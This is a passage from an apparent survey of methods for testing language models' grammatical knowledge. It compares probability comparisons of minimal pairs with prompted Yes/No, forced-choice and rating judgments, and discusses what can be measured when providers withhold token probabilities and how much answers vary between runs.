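Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match those probabilities better than the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained with a different random seed. The researchers found no such advantage and conclude that the answers contain real information about grammar, but not the same information that the model uses to produce sentences. They acknowledge that failing to find an effect doesn't rule it out, but the result is a reason not to treat a Yes/No score as a more accurate measurement of the margin.

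Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, proposes that probabilities test something like production and prompts something like comprehension. The evidence comes from sentences whose stress does or doesn't fit the context. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All 17 instruction-tuned models beat chance when Pasternak compared probabilities, but forced-choice prompts did much better in the larger Gemma 4 models, reaching 95.3%.

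Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom put a word in capitals or bold without a reason, so the low probability of the marking obscures the difference between the two sentences. In a forced choice, the marking is already in the input, so the model doesn't have to produce it. As this explanation predicts, replacing the usual marking with random strings of symbols lowered the accuracy of probability comparisons more than that of forced choices. The same reasoning might apply to minimal pairs made of very strange sentences, but the study tested only stress.

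Yes/No questions did worst in Pasternak's study, whereas Ide and colleagues found them better than forced choice. Pasternak asked every forced-choice question in both orders, which may explain part of the difference. The sentences also matter, since both sentences in Pasternak's pairs are grammatical and it is easier to tell what the question is about when they appear side by side.

### When a provider doesn't release probabilities

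Commercial providers often restrict access to probabilities. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of the last models where they were still available. If a provider still returns probabilities for the model's own answers, we can use Yes/No scoring, but we can't compute the margin between two given sentences.

If researchers can see only a model's text answers, they can ask it to choose between two sentences, presented in both orders, or to rate a sentence. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), for example, uses ratings from 1 to 5 for sentences in English and Norwegian. Researchers can also repeat a question and count the answers. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) ran each of 2,368 items 50 times, always in a new session so that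 earlier items couldn't influence the answer.

Counting answers gives a rough estimate of a probability. Suppose a model answers "Yes" 99.9% of the time for the grammatical sentence and 99% of the time for the other. Yes/No scoring would count this pair as correct, but if the model were asked about each sentence 50 times, all 100 answers would be "Yes" more than half the time.

Answers can also vary enough to change the total score. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, asks recent models for grammar judgments. The best and worst of three runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 percentage points, about twice the difference chance would produce with 100 sentences. The benchmark deliberately uses hard sentences that had misled other models, so easier ones may give more stable results. Its main score uses a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always give its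 most probable answer. This makes the answers more repeatable, but we can no longer estimate how probable each answer was by counting how often the model gives it.
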